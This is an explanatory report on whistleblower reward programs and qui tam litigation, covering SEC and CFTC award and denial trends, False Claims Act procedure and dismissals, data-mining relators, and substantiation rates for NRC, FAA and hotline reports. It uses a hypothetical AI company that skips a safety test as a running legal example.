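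National Law Review's *Recent SEC Whistleblower Award Denial Unnecessarily Risks Agency's Ability* (2026) describes the SEC's refusal to grant an award to a whistleblower who had helped uncover an apparent attempt to mislead a court and escape accountability. The SEC based its refusal on what the article calls an "arguably narrow and technical reading" of its rules. The article comes from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in the matter. Its complaint is about eligibility, though, and the denial is controversial because the tip was useful.

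The SEC also rewards some whistleblowers whose own conduct was flawed, if their information is good enough. In fiscal 2025 it reduced four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, and eight because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long to report. A person might delay to keep a salary, or to let the fraud and the eventual penalty grow.

### Stricter screening or a turn against whistleblowers?

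Denials have risen since 2022, and the SEC and whistleblower advocates explain the rise differently. The SEC says its denials are part of an effort to work faster, because frivolous claims use up resources and delay the review of claims that might succeed. In fiscal 2025, about half of its preliminary decisions (198 of 394) were preliminary summary dispositions, which are quick decisions on claims that fail for a simple reason. In the other 196, which were ordinary preliminary decisions, staff recommended denial in 114 and an award in 82.

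A faster procedure can raise the number of denials in a year without any change in standards. If staff clear 100 hopeless claims in one spring after years of delay, the denial rate jumps that year, even though the SEC would eventually have denied the same claims.

Advocates think the program is losing support. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC denied all 24 award claims it decided between October and December 2025. It was only the second time since 2016 that the program had granted no awards in the first quarter of a fiscal year. This followed the lowest annual award total since 2017. Constantine Cannon's *SEC Annual Whistleblower Report Confirms Drop Off In Whistleblower Awards* (2026) suggests that the poor results might explain why the agency barely publicised its fiscal 2025 report.

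Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office and now a lawyer for whistleblowers, took a milder view of the same report. In Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), he found "reason for cautious optimism". The 82 preliminary recommendations in favour of awards partly support this, because final awards tend to follow them.

The fiscal 2026 results, which the SEC published on 16 November 2026, partly support him. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) counts 65 individual awards worth more than $158 million. The table combines these figures with the enforcement figures in WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) and the fiscal 2024 award totals in the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

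| Fiscal year | Enforcement actions filed | People rewarded | Total awarded | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | 47 | over $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 456 | 48 | over $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 348 | 65 | over $158 million | $2.4 million |

In 2025, the year that caused the alarm, the total amount awarded fell by three-quarters, but the number of people rewarded did not fall. Awards are a percentage of what the SEC collects, so the total can drop sharply just because no very large case reaches the end of the process that year. Both the number and the total rose in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to pay. The quarter in which every decision was a denial turned out to be unrepresentative of the year. That quarter also included a long government shutdown, which may have delayed awards, although it evidently didn't delay denials.

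The critics have a better case about the size of ordinary awards. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size*, published before the fiscal year ended, counted $88 million for 25 people and found that three of them had received nearly 90 percent of it. The other 22 shared about $11 million, an average of half a million dollars each. The article's description of the average award as historically low fits only the typical award, because the mean of its figures is $3.5 million, well above the mean for 2025. Smoak, who also writes for a firm that represents whistleblowers, calls the SEC's approach "more stingy" but believes the agency still strongly supports the program.

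Outten & Golden (2026), another firm that represents whistleblowers, interprets the 2026 orders as a sign that the SEC now evaluates claims more predictably. It also warns that the SEC reports by fiscal year while many outside tallies use calendar years, and that one order can cover several people or cases. Whistleblowers' lawyers supply much of the commentary on both sides. They gain from larger awards, but also have a reason to assure potential clients that the program works.

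Advocates quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* warn that continued denials will make people less willing to speak up. There is no sign of that in the tip counts so far. Excluding the two mass filers, tips rose by more than a third in fiscal 2025, while awards fell to their lowest total in eight years. But people may not have noticed yet that awards have become rarer. A rising count could also hide a loss of the best informants. In the earlier models of the sender's calculation, people with a career to lose stop reporting before people with nothing at stake.

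The SEC filed 40 percent fewer enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 than two years earlier, and that fall could end up mattering more than how it treats claims. Because rewards come long after tips, many of the 65 awards in 2026 probably come from cases brought in busier years. Fewer new cases will mean fewer penalties above $1 million to share, so more whistleblowers will go unrewarded even when their tips are accurate. WilmerHale reports that the SEC's leadership rejects case counts as a measure of success and wants staff to concentrate on fraud and serious harm to investors. A tip about a lesser violation may therefore be less likely to lead to a case than it was in 2024.

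### The commodities regulator

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, runs a similar but smaller reward program. In fiscal 2024, the CFTC (2024) granted 15 applications worth over $42 million and denied 274. Its denial rate was about 95 percent, ten points higher than the SEC's a year later. The CFTC denied those applications because they didn't meet the legal requirements for an award, and a few people applying for a share of every case can account for many of a small agency's denials, so the higher rate doesn't show that CFTC informants were less honest.

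In fiscal 2025 the CFTC received 1,697 tips and about 203 reward applications, according to whistleblower.law, which also mentions a significant number of denials. The agency granted only three applications, for a total of about $4.6 million. It had received just 47 more tips the year before, according to Schmitt (2026) in *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*. He quotes a critic who calls the program "in crisis" because it fails to process cases or pay awards. According to whistleblower.law, the trouble is partly due to how Congress set up the program's funding.

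The CFTC's payouts then recovered, with more than $150 million awarded to ten people between July and September 2026, according to Newsroom America. The count had reached 15 awards by 23 September, according to Fuson's *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (2026). By comparison, the program had awarded a little over $390 million from its start to the end of fiscal 2025, according to Phillips & Cohen's *CFTC's Whistleblower Program has Collected over $3.2 Billion since 2014*. In November, the CFTC awarded a further sum of more than $11 million to 14 people, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026).

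Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, the number of tips fell by 3 percent and the number of successful applications fell by 80 percent. The swings in successful applications are plausibly due to when large cases finish and how quickly the agency processes applications. Informants are very unlikely to have become that much less reliable in twelve months and then recovered by the following summer.

The CFTC also proposed amendments to its whistleblower rule in July 2026 (Jaeger, 2026, *CFTC proposes to amend Whistleblower Rule, signals more enforcement activity*). Newsroom America lists a final rule under which the CFTC will presume that smaller awards should be 30 percent, the maximum. The SEC has had a similar presumption since December 2020 for awards that it expects to be no more than $5 million. It applies when the whistleblower wasn't involved in the wrongdoing, didn't delay unreasonably and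 didn't interfere with the company's internal reporting system. Such a rule makes the size of a small award easier to predict, but it doesn't help applicants whose information the agency never used.

### What neither agency publishes

Neither the SEC nor the CFTC publishes how many tips its staff drop at first reading, how many they refer to investigators, or how many prove untrue, and neither separates lies from honest mistakes. The SEC doesn't total its denials by reason, but it posts many of the individual orders, so an outsider could count the reasons in those. That count could help settle the dispute over denials, because stricter screening should mostly add denials of people whose tips had no connection with the case, while a turn against whistleblowers should add denials of people whose information staff had used.

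It would still leave out the tips that never led to a case. If SEC staff dropped 10,000 tips in a year, the published figures would not show how many were made up, how many were copies of letters already on file, and how many were accurate accounts of conduct that the SEC has no power to punish, such as a private AI company skipping a safety test without telling investors anything false about it.

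## What happens to whistleblower lawsuits under the False Claims Act?

An AI company that skips a safety test but tells investors nothing false about it may still be liable if it sells the model to the government. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An insider who knows about the false claim can bring a qui tam suit as a relator as well as report it.

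Congress passed the Act during the Civil War because suppliers were cheating the Union Army. One officer paid $119 each for 1,000 mules, some of them blind and diseased, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's *The False Claims Act Works* (2026). Grassley led the 1986 amendments that strengthened the law, and settlements and judgments since then total more than $85 billion. Whistleblower (qui tam) suits accounted for $5.3 billion of the record $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

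A bad accusation can cost the accused far more as a lawsuit than as a tip. An agency can drop a tip without the accused ever hearing of it, but a lawsuit continues until the relator, the government or a court ends it.

### From a sealed complaint to a verdict

Suppose the researcher's company has a $20 million contract to supply a model to a federal agency. The company states on its invoices that the model passed a safety test, but she knows nobody ran the test. She hires a lawyer and files a complaint in federal court. The court keeps the complaint secret, or "under seal", for at least 60 days, and only the government receives a copy. The Justice Department investigates during this time and routinely obtains extensions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Issues Guidance to Expedite FCA Investigations Involving Benefits Fraud* (2026).

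The Department can then take over the suit, with its lawyers in charge and the researcher in a secondary role. If it declines, the court unseals the complaint and she may continue the suit alone. The Department can also ask the court to dismiss the suit, even if she objects. If she wins and the court counts the whole $20 million as the government's loss, the company will owe $60 million before penalties. Relators typically receive 15 to 30 percent, so her share would be between $9 million and $18 million.

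A declined case can occupy a defendant for years. In September 2020 Brook Jackson started work at Ventavia, which ran three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She told her supervisors, and then the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that the sites were breaking the trial's rules. Ventavia dismissed her the day she contacted the FDA, about two weeks after she started. In January 2021 she sued Ventavia, Pfizer and a third company, alleging that they had defrauded the government, which was buying the vaccine.

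The Department declined to take over the case. The district court dismissed her complaint, then let her file a new version. The companies were still defending the case almost six years after she filed it, when a federal appeals court ruled against her on 13 November 2026 in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (opinion by Judge Willett, 2026).

A long case can still be a strong one. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a jury in South Carolina returned a $15 million verdict against the contractor Fluor over lost government property. The suit's docket number dates from 2013.

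Suing is also hard on relators. Once the court unseals the complaint, the public can see who brought the suit, and the relator may need lawyers for a decade. The relator can also end up with nothing even if the government wins. A veteran who had driven supply convoys in Iraq sued the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, alleging kickbacks and other abuses. The government took over, dropped his claims and settled different ones for more than $13 million. He received no share, and Gibson Dunn reports that in 2026 an appeals court held that he could not recover his legal fees either. These burdens probably deter some people who would happily fill in an online tip form.

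### Who files the suits

*Government Control over Qui Tam Suits and Separation of Powers* (Li, 2025) reports that relators filed 712 qui tam suits in fiscal 2023. They filed 980 in fiscal 2024 and 1,297 in fiscal 2025, both records. By the end of April 2026 they had filed more than 780 in fiscal 2026, a pace that would give over 1,300 for the year. The Justice Department has not yet published the full count for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. It published the fiscal 2025 count in January 2026.

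Data miners account for much of the increase. They have filed more than 45 percent of all qui tam suits since fiscal 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints*. A former Department official also attributes some of the increase to relators who use AI to search for signs of fraud.

If the 45 percent covers fiscal 2024 onwards, everyone else filed at most about 1,700 suits in two and a half years, or fewer than 700 a year, slightly below the total for all relators in fiscal 2023. So filings by insiders may not have grown while the total nearly doubled. As with the SEC's two mass filers, the headline number mostly reflects people without inside knowledge.

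The type of fraud fits this explanation. Almost all the growth in 2025 came from suits outside health care and defence, according to *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, by the TAF Coalition, a group that supports relators. This category includes fraud on pandemic loans, and the government has published data about the borrowers.

Because there are few public records of AI training runs, data miners would have to work from what developers publish, for instance by searching safety reports for contradictions.

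Insiders remain important in some fields. Suits about cybersecurity rose substantially in fiscal 2025, and most came from technical staff who alleged that their employer had ignored warnings or stored sensitive information improperly. Brenna Jenny, the Department official who oversees this work, described the trend in a January speech summarised in Morgan Lewis' *Commercial Litigation Branch Head Outlines DOJ Enforcement Priorities, Reinforces (c)(2)(a) Dismissal Authority* (2026). An AI developer with federal contracts could face the same kind of suit from its security team.

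### What happens to the other 78 percent

According to the Department of Justice, the government has pursued and recovered money in about 22 percent of qui tam suits in recent years. The department doesn't specify the years or explain how it counts suits still under seal.

The remaining 78 percent includes suits that relators lost or abandoned, but also suits they won on their own and suits still under investigation. Because filings have risen so quickly, this last group could be large.

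Declined cases also brought in $2.29 billion in settlements and judgments in fiscal 2025, or 43 percent of the qui tam total, according to the TAF Coalition. The previous record was $1.20 billion in 2022, when declined cases made up almost 60 percent of the total.

However, the 2025 figure includes a $1.6 billion judgment against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, and a $290 million judgment against CVS Caremark. The government has not received this money because both companies have appealed. Without those two judgments, declined cases produced about $400 million, a little over a tenth of the remaining qui tam total. That is still a lot of money from cases the government chose not to run, but we can't tell from a dollar total how many of them succeeded.

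The Department's reasons for declining also vary, and under a policy introduced in May 2026 it may leave a case to the relator because the case looks sound and simple. The policy creates a faster review for suits alleging fraud on federally funded benefits programs run by the states. The Department's lawyers should finish the review within 60 days if they can, and within 120 at most. They can then let the relator proceed, investigate further or seek dismissal. According to Gibson Dunn, the considerations in favour of letting the relator proceed are that the scheme is not novel or complex, the available information supports the allegations, the potential damages are below $10 million, and there are aggravating factors such as concealment.

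A relator whose facts are right can also lose on the law. In a suit against the City of Detroit, the relators alleged that the city's contractor had used a 40-minute pickup window to measure the punctuality of transport for disabled passengers, when the federal rule allowed 30 minutes. In April 2026 an appeals court ruled for the city because its certificates only promised future compliance, and breaking such a promise generally can't support a fraud claim under the Act. The ruling didn't depend on what the contractor had done. The AI researcher could lose for the same reason if her employer had only promised to run the safety test.

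The government's record before the 1986 amendments is another reason not to assume that a case lacks merit because the government didn't act on it. According to Senator Chuck Grassley, a 1981 report found that the Justice Department had taken civil action in only 28 of 393 civil fraud cases referred by other federal agencies. The officials who referred those cases had no reward to gain, and it is hard to believe that 93 percent of the cases were baseless.

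### Lawyers and repeat filers

Li summarises several large studies of which relators succeed in qui tam suits. David Kwok studied suits from 1986 to 2009 and found that "repeat players", firms that repeatedly bring such cases, had a good record of persuading the government to take them over.

David Freeman Engstrom published several papers on suits filed between 1986 and 2011. He found that the firms representing relators play a positive role and have higher success rates. He also rejected the view that the growth in qui tam suits was an inefficient "gold rush" by private enforcers.

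A plausible explanation for both findings is that experienced lawyers screen their clients. A firm paid from a share of the recovery loses years of work on a bad case, and it has a reputation to protect because the same Department lawyers will read its next complaint. An insider who wants to sue must first persuade such a firm to take the case, whereas a tipster can write directly to an agency. However, a firm's high takeover rate may partly reflect things other than the quality of its cases. Department lawyers may read a familiar firm's complaints more favourably, or the firm may have learned which subjects they like.

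Engstrom also concluded that the Department decides strategically which cases to take over. If so, its decisions depend on more than the strength of the evidence, and outsiders can infer less about whether an accusation was true when the Department declines a case.

Christina Broderick, who studied suits from 1987 to 2004, was more critical. She observed that many were frivolous and wanted the Attorney General to have more control over them. Her finding is compatible with Engstrom's, because a system can attract many weak suits and still be worth having if the strong ones recover enough money. The two researchers differ mainly on how much policymakers should worry about the weak suits.

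All three sets of data end by 2011, long before data miners were filing almost half of all suits. A company that files twenty suits from one spreadsheet may repeat the same mistake in all of them, whereas twenty insiders who share a law firm each have separate knowledge of what their employers did.

### How the government ends a suit

Private enforcement has a long history of abuse. From the fourteenth century, English statutes let informers sue offenders and share the penalty with the Crown. By the sixteenth century, some informers made a living from it. Li describes how they took money from offenders to drop a case or lose it on purpose, and sued people wrongfully, sometimes in distant courts, so that settling was cheaper than defending the case. England abolished the last of these suits in 1951.

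Congress gave the US government two ways to curb such conduct. A relator can't settle or withdraw a suit if the government validly objects, which makes it harder to take money in exchange for silence after filing. The government can also have a suit dismissed over the relator's objection, as long as the relator has had a chance for a hearing.

For years courts disagreed about how freely the government could dismiss these lawsuits, particularly after it had declined a case. The Supreme Court settled most of this in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023). It held that the government can intervene in a case it had declined and then seek dismissal at any stage. Judges should apply the ordinary rule for a party that wants to drop its own lawsuit. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, finding no such unilateral power in the statute.

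The Department's internal policy on when to use the power comes from a 2018 memo by Michael Granston, then one of its senior lawyers. The table lists the memo's seven grounds. The first five examples come from *Qui Tam Dismissals Are Spiking*, a podcast by Husch Blackwell, a law firm that defends companies. The last two are hypothetical.

| Ground for dismissal | Example |
|---|---|
| The suit lacks merit | Relators sued the Federal Reserve, although the Act covers fraud on the government and not fraud by it |
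| It is parasitic or opportunistic | A relator sued a financial institution that was already far into settlement talks with the government |
| It interferes with an agency's policies or programs | A relator tried to make the Department of Agriculture change its rules for the citrus industry |
| It hampers the government's control of its own litigation | A relator sued about 300 companies over natural gas royalties, and the government wanted to pursue only some of them |
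| It endangers classified information or national security | A relator sued a major defence contractor over sensitive work |
| It would use up too many government resources | An agency would have to spend years producing documents for a claim worth little |
| The relator made egregious procedural errors | A relator never gives the government the evidence behind the complaint |

Only the first of these grounds concerns whether the accusation is sound, and the memo's "meritless" suits are mainly those that could not succeed even if every alleged fact were true. The Department usually lets a factually doubtful case go ahead, according to Husch Blackwell. If the case is baseless, a judge will probably reject it, and if it succeeds, the government gets most of the money.

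Very occasionally, the Department seeks dismissal because its own investigation has shown conclusively that the relator's factual claims are wrong, for instance if a relator says that a doctor never had a licence and the records show that she always did. These dismissals are the closest this system comes to an official finding that an accusation was untrue, but they don't establish whether the relator lied.

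The best-known use of the memo involved Venari Partners, a professional relator that did business as National Health Care Analysis Group. Around the end of 2018, the Department moved to dismiss eleven of the company's suits, all concerning nurse educators, over its objections. Courts disagreed about the legal standard, which *Polansky* had not yet settled. Within about a year, they dismissed ten of the eleven suits, according to PubKGroup's *Granston Motions Prove to be Effective Tools Against Professional Relator*.

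The Department can handle suits that share a theme more easily together, because much of the same analysis applies to each. Defendants still had to respond separately, and the Department had to argue its motions before different judges. By contrast, an agency that receives eleven similar tips can close them all with one internal decision.

Dismissals then became rare again, at about six a year under the Biden administration, but rose to 25 in 2025. "(c)(2)(A) is back", Jenny said in her January speech, referring to the clause that lets the government dismiss these suits. She said the government would likely use it when a claim has no merit, or when the allegations are already public or under government investigation. Morgan Lewis points out that even a few dozen dismissals would be a very small fraction of the 1,297 suits filed in fiscal 2025; 25 dismissals would be about 2 percent.

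The number of dismissals somewhat understates the Department's influence, because the Department also presses relators to withdraw suits it considers meritless. Jenny said Department lawyers should consider dismissal every time they decline a case. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Rewrites the Rules on Whistleblower Suits* (2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 the Department added a similar instruction to the Justice Manual, its internal rulebook, and told lawyers to keep reconsidering dismissal as a declined case proceeds.

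Paul Perkins, who helped oversee the revision before he joined a law firm that defends companies, expects it to lead to more dismissals. In a Bloomberg interview that appears in Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026), he said the revision also gives defendants an opening to petition for dismissal. If he is right, a future rise in dismissals could reflect better-organised defendants as well as weaker suits. Lawyers in the field disagree about how much the revision will change in practice, according to Law360's *FCA Bar Debates Impact Of Updated Justice Manual*.

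The government used this power to end Jackson's suit over the vaccine trial. After she filed her new complaint, it intervened and asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that her claims lacked merit, that they conflicted with public-health policy, and that the case would burden the FDA and other agencies with demands for documents and oversight. The district judge agreed, and the appeals court held that he had acted within his discretion. The second and third arguments would apply equally to a true accusation, and the case ended without a trial on what had happened at Ventavia's sites.

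Li thinks the Department should use its dismissal power much more. She cites studies that put the dismissal rate below 5 percent, although most cases recover nothing. She infers that hundreds of cases with limited merit go ahead every year in the name of the United States. She would let a declined case continue only if the Department judged it comparable to one it would have brought itself.

This proposal would spare some defendants long litigation, but the Department would have to assess every case thoroughly before declining it. At present, it can decline a case it has no time to evaluate and leave the relator to pursue it in court. If the Department were short of staff, a rule like Li's could therefore eliminate good cases along with bad ones.

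On 1 September 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously overturned a 2024 Florida ruling that qui tam suits violate the Constitution's rules on appointing federal officers, but it sent two other constitutional objections back to the lower court (Morgan Lewis, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions*, 2026). Janssen is raising a constitutional challenge in its appeal. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) predicts that the issue will reach the Supreme Court, where three justices have said there are substantial arguments against qui tam suits.

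### Sorting the data miners

On 30 April 2026 the Department announced FOCUS (Fraud Oversight through Careful Use of Statistics), an initiative that offers data miners a closer working relationship if their methods are good. They can meet the Department's civil fraud lawyers to explain how they find suspected fraud and check their results. They don't have to attend a meeting before suing, but the Department will give priority to data miners who show that they have done careful work before filing, know the rules of the program in question and can make legally sufficient allegations.

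The Department of Justice says its results in pandemic-loan cases suggest "a lower overall success rate" for data miners' qui tam suits than for its own. It has obtained about 840 settlements and judgments, worth more than $850 million, over pandemic-relief programs run by the Small Business Administration. More than three-quarters came from cases that the Department had started itself.

That inference depends on how many suits each side brought, which the Department leaves out. Relators were responsible for at most about 210 of the 840 results. Their success rate would be up to 70 percent if they had filed 300 suits, but up to about 10 percent if they had filed 2,000. Many of their suits are also recent and may still be under seal.

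The Department may well be right, though. It can use detailed loan records that the public can't see, so it should be better at picking out guilty borrowers. Data miners have also filed at least about 1,300 suits of all kinds since fiscal 2024. If a large share of those suits concerned pandemic loans, 210 successes would be a modest number so far.

A data miner's typical error is a mistaken accusation. Suppose a relator compares two public databases and finds that a company borrowed enough to pay 40 people but lists only five employees. The company may have lied about its payroll, or the second database may leave out part-time staff or cover only one of the company's offices. The relator has never spoken to anyone at the company and can't tell which explanation is right.

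Under the FOCUS guidance, data miners should look for innocent explanations of this kind before they sue. They should also be able to explain how the data and other evidence together suggest that a statement was false and that the company knew it. Federal courts already require anyone alleging fraud to describe the circumstances in detail, and an unusual number in a spreadsheet may not be enough. An insider can often supply the missing evidence, such as an email from a manager admitting that the payroll figure is wrong.

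Knowing the program's rules matters as much as having the data. In January 2026 a private membership club agreed to pay about $2.4 million over a pandemic loan because the rules excluded clubs that restrict membership for reasons other than capacity. A relator who didn't know about this exclusion would miss the violation, and one who didn't know about the exception for capacity might sue every club that limits membership, including those that do so only because they are full.

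Pandemic-loan cases recover about $1 million each on average, so a relator's share is usually between $150,000 and $300,000. That is a small reward for an insider who may lose a career, but it can be a good business for a company that can run the same search on thousands of borrowers, even if most of the suits fail.

Gibson Dunn, which defends companies, notes that the Department has not addressed the investors who now finance some of these suits. Outside funding can help a relator who has a good case but no savings. It may also weaken the screening lawyers do when they risk their own time and money, particularly if an investor funds many suits and needs only a few to succeed.

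Data miners also depend more on the government than insiders do. The public disclosure bar can block a relator's suit if it is based on information that is already public, so data miners have a strong reason to persuade the Department to take over. If the Department declines, a data miner may have no case left to pursue, whereas an insider can still go to court with her own knowledge of what happened.

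## How often do insider reports prove true, and does payment change that?

Figures from reward programs can't show how many tips are true, because agency staff never fully check most of them. Some safety regulators and company hotlines look into most of the reports they receive and publish the share they confirm. These substantiation rates range from under a tenth to about half, partly because each organisation counts something different.

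### Reports about nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees nuclear reactors and companies that handle radioactive materials. Like an AI regulator, it needs people inside technically complex organisations to tell it what its inspectors miss. It pays no rewards. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations*, workers who prove retaliation have to seek back pay from the Department of Labor because the NRC can't award it.

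The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) defines an allegation, the agency's term for a tip, as an assertion of impropriety or inadequacy that nobody has yet shown to be valid. A review board of at least three people considers each allegation. The board can order an inspection or investigation, ask the plant's operator to look into the matter, refer it to another agency, or decide that no action is needed. The NRC then tells the sender what it concluded. It aims to finish simple cases within six months.

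Suppose a maintenance worker reports that nobody carried out a scheduled pump inspection and that his supervisor cut his hours for asking about it. The NRC treats this as one allegation with two concerns and evaluates each separately.

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. From 2020 to 2024, it substantiated an average of about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of concerns about materials. The 2024 rates were lower, at 18 and 39 percent, but some materials concerns were still open.

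The NRC doesn't explain why the rate for materials is twice as high. One likely reason is that those concerns are easier to check. Many are about products that contain small amounts of radioactive material, such as gunsights and smoke detectors, which consumers have seen for sale online. An official can look up the listing and find out whether the seller has a licence. Reactor concerns are often about retaliation, and to confirm it an investigator has to establish a manager's motive.

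Two of the NRC's counting rules also affect the rates. It normally leaves out problems that a plant has already logged for repair, unless the person reporting them thinks the plant is handling them badly. Many of those reports would have been true, so leaving them out probably lowers the rate. The NRC also counts suspected wrongdoing that companies report about their own staff, and such reports made up 48 percent of wrongdoing concerns in 2024. The published rates therefore reflect more than the reliability of individual insiders.

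### What "substantiated" means

A concern can be substantiated even if nobody broke a rule. For example, the NRC may confirm that workers at a plant are afraid to raise safety problems, but it can't issue a violation notice because no regulation covers this.

The NRC's tables by site use a more generous measure, counting a whole allegation as substantiated if at least one of its concerns is (*Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received*). The maintenance worker's allegation would count if the pump inspection really was missed, even if his supervisor had cut everyone's hours that month.

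A much stricter measure is whether a tip led the regulator to act. Between January 2020 and November 2024, the NRC substantiated 30 allegations about the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Only three led to a regulatory response such as a violation notice or an order, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response*. Counting only those three would miss nine out of ten tips that were at least partly true.

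### Two plants with a surge of reports

In 2024, allegations from people on site rose from 4 to 20 at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida and from 3 to 11 at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois. The NRC looked more closely at both.

After interviewing about 75 people in the operations department at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant, inspectors concluded that senior managers had created an atmosphere in which most operators would not raise safety concerns with their superiors. By May 2026 the NRC had substantiated seven of the allegations it received about the plant in 2024. But it closed all six of that year's retaliation concerns without substantiating any, and a third of the people who raised those concerns had decided not to pursue them.

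At the Quad Cities nuclear plant, inspectors spoke to 179 people and found that workers were comfortable raising concerns. One anonymous report claimed otherwise, but it was too vague for the NRC to evaluate. By May 2026 the NRC had not substantiated any of the 2024 allegations about the plant.

A sudden rise in reports is therefore a good reason to inspect a company but weak evidence of what the inspectors will find. Early counts of substantiated reports can also be too low. By November 2024, the NRC had substantiated only three of that year's allegations about Saint Lucie, less than half the number it eventually substantiated.

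### What happens to the true reports that nobody confirms

If investigators never confirm a false report, the substantiation rate is:

*share of reports that are true × chance that investigators confirm a true report*

If investigators confirm 22 percent of reports, and they confirm four out of five true ones, about 28 percent of reports are true. If they confirm only half of the true ones, 44 percent are true. The NRC doesn't publish an estimate of how many true reports it fails to confirm, so its rate is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the share that are true.

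Some reports remain unconfirmed because the person who made them withdraws them. By the end of April 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had substantiated none of the retaliation concerns from 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. It had closed about a quarter of the reactor concerns that met its initial test for retaliation, and in 83 percent of those closed cases the worker had withdrawn the complaint before the NRC reached a conclusion. Workers might withdraw because their complaint was weak, but also because they have found a new job or are exhausted.

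Other reports are wrong about the violation but still point to a real problem. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* describes an allegation that trainee reactor operators had deliberately falsified their training records by signing for watches they had not completed. Investigators didn't find enough evidence of wrongdoing, but they did find that people at the plant widely misunderstood the rules. The tip was probably mistaken, as this report uses the term, but it was still useful because the plant's managers would presumably want to know about the misunderstanding.

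Accusations can also take years to be confirmed. People accused the German payments company Wirecard of suspect accounting in 2008, 2015 and 2016. Each time, the company alleged that they were manipulating the market, and the German financial regulator investigated them. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that it could not find $2 billion that was supposed to be in its accounts, and its share price fell from €104 to below €2 in nine days. *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) uses the case to show what hostility to whistleblowers can cost investors. A substantiation rate calculated in 2019 would have counted all those accusations as unproven.

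Agencies may stop publishing even this imperfect information. The NRC's investigators closed 62 investigations in fiscal 2025 and reached a finding in every one, but they didn't publish how many findings substantiated the allegations. They had published that breakdown in earlier years, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026).

### Aviation complaints and company hotlines

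The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirms a much smaller share of complaints. It received 728 whistleblower complaints between 2020 and 2023, and more than 90 percent ended without a finding that anyone had broken a rule, according to a Seattle Times analysis summarised by Whistleblower Network News. Like the NRC, the FAA offers whistleblowers no reward.

The FAA dismissed nearly four in ten of the complaints before the fact-finding stage, for reasons such as a lack of information or repetition of earlier allegations, according to AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*. The FAA disputes parts of the analysis and says it investigates more complaints than the newspaper claimed.

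If the newspaper's figures are right, about 440 complaints reached fact-finding and fewer than 73 of those, at most 17 percent, led to a violation finding. That is close to the NRC's 2024 rate for reactors, even though the FAA's figure counts only violations. The overall figure of under 10 percent therefore reflects complaints the FAA dismissed early as well as complaints that were wrong.

Substantiation rates are higher for company hotlines. NAVEX, which sells hotline services, publishes annual benchmarks showing that in recent years its median client has substantiated somewhat more than 40 percent of the reports it investigated. NAVEX has a commercial interest in showing that hotlines work, and its clients are judging complaints about themselves. Many of the complaints are also about everyday matters, such as a rude manager, which are easier to confirm than a rigged safety test.

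| Channel | Volume | Share confirmed | What counts as confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, reactor concerns | 261 allegations in 2024, including materials | About 22% | The concern is valid, even if it breaks no rule |
| NRC, materials concerns | Included above | About 47% | The same |
| FAA whistleblower complaints | 728 in four years | Under 10% | The FAA finds a violation |
| NAVEX clients' hotlines | About 1.5 reports a year per 100 employees | Somewhat over 40% | The company finds the report wholly or partly true |

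In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used NAVEX's data and found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. Hearing about problems early may have helped these companies fix them, or well-run companies may attract more reports. Either way, a large number of reports didn't mean that a company was in worse trouble or that its staff were making things up.

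None of these channels pays for reports, and in most of them more than half of reports go unconfirmed. Unproven reports are therefore common even without rewards. A critic who blames rewards for bad tips would have to show that an even larger share of reports goes unconfirmed in channels that pay.

### Does payment bring in true reports?

Tips can increase for reasons other than money, so an increase after a reward program opens doesn't prove that the rewards caused it. In the first five months of 2024, the FAA received more than eleven times as many whistleblower reports about Boeing as in all of 2023, according to Fortune (2024), though it had offered no money. A panel had blown off a Boeing 737 in flight that January, and the agency had encouraged employees to come forward.

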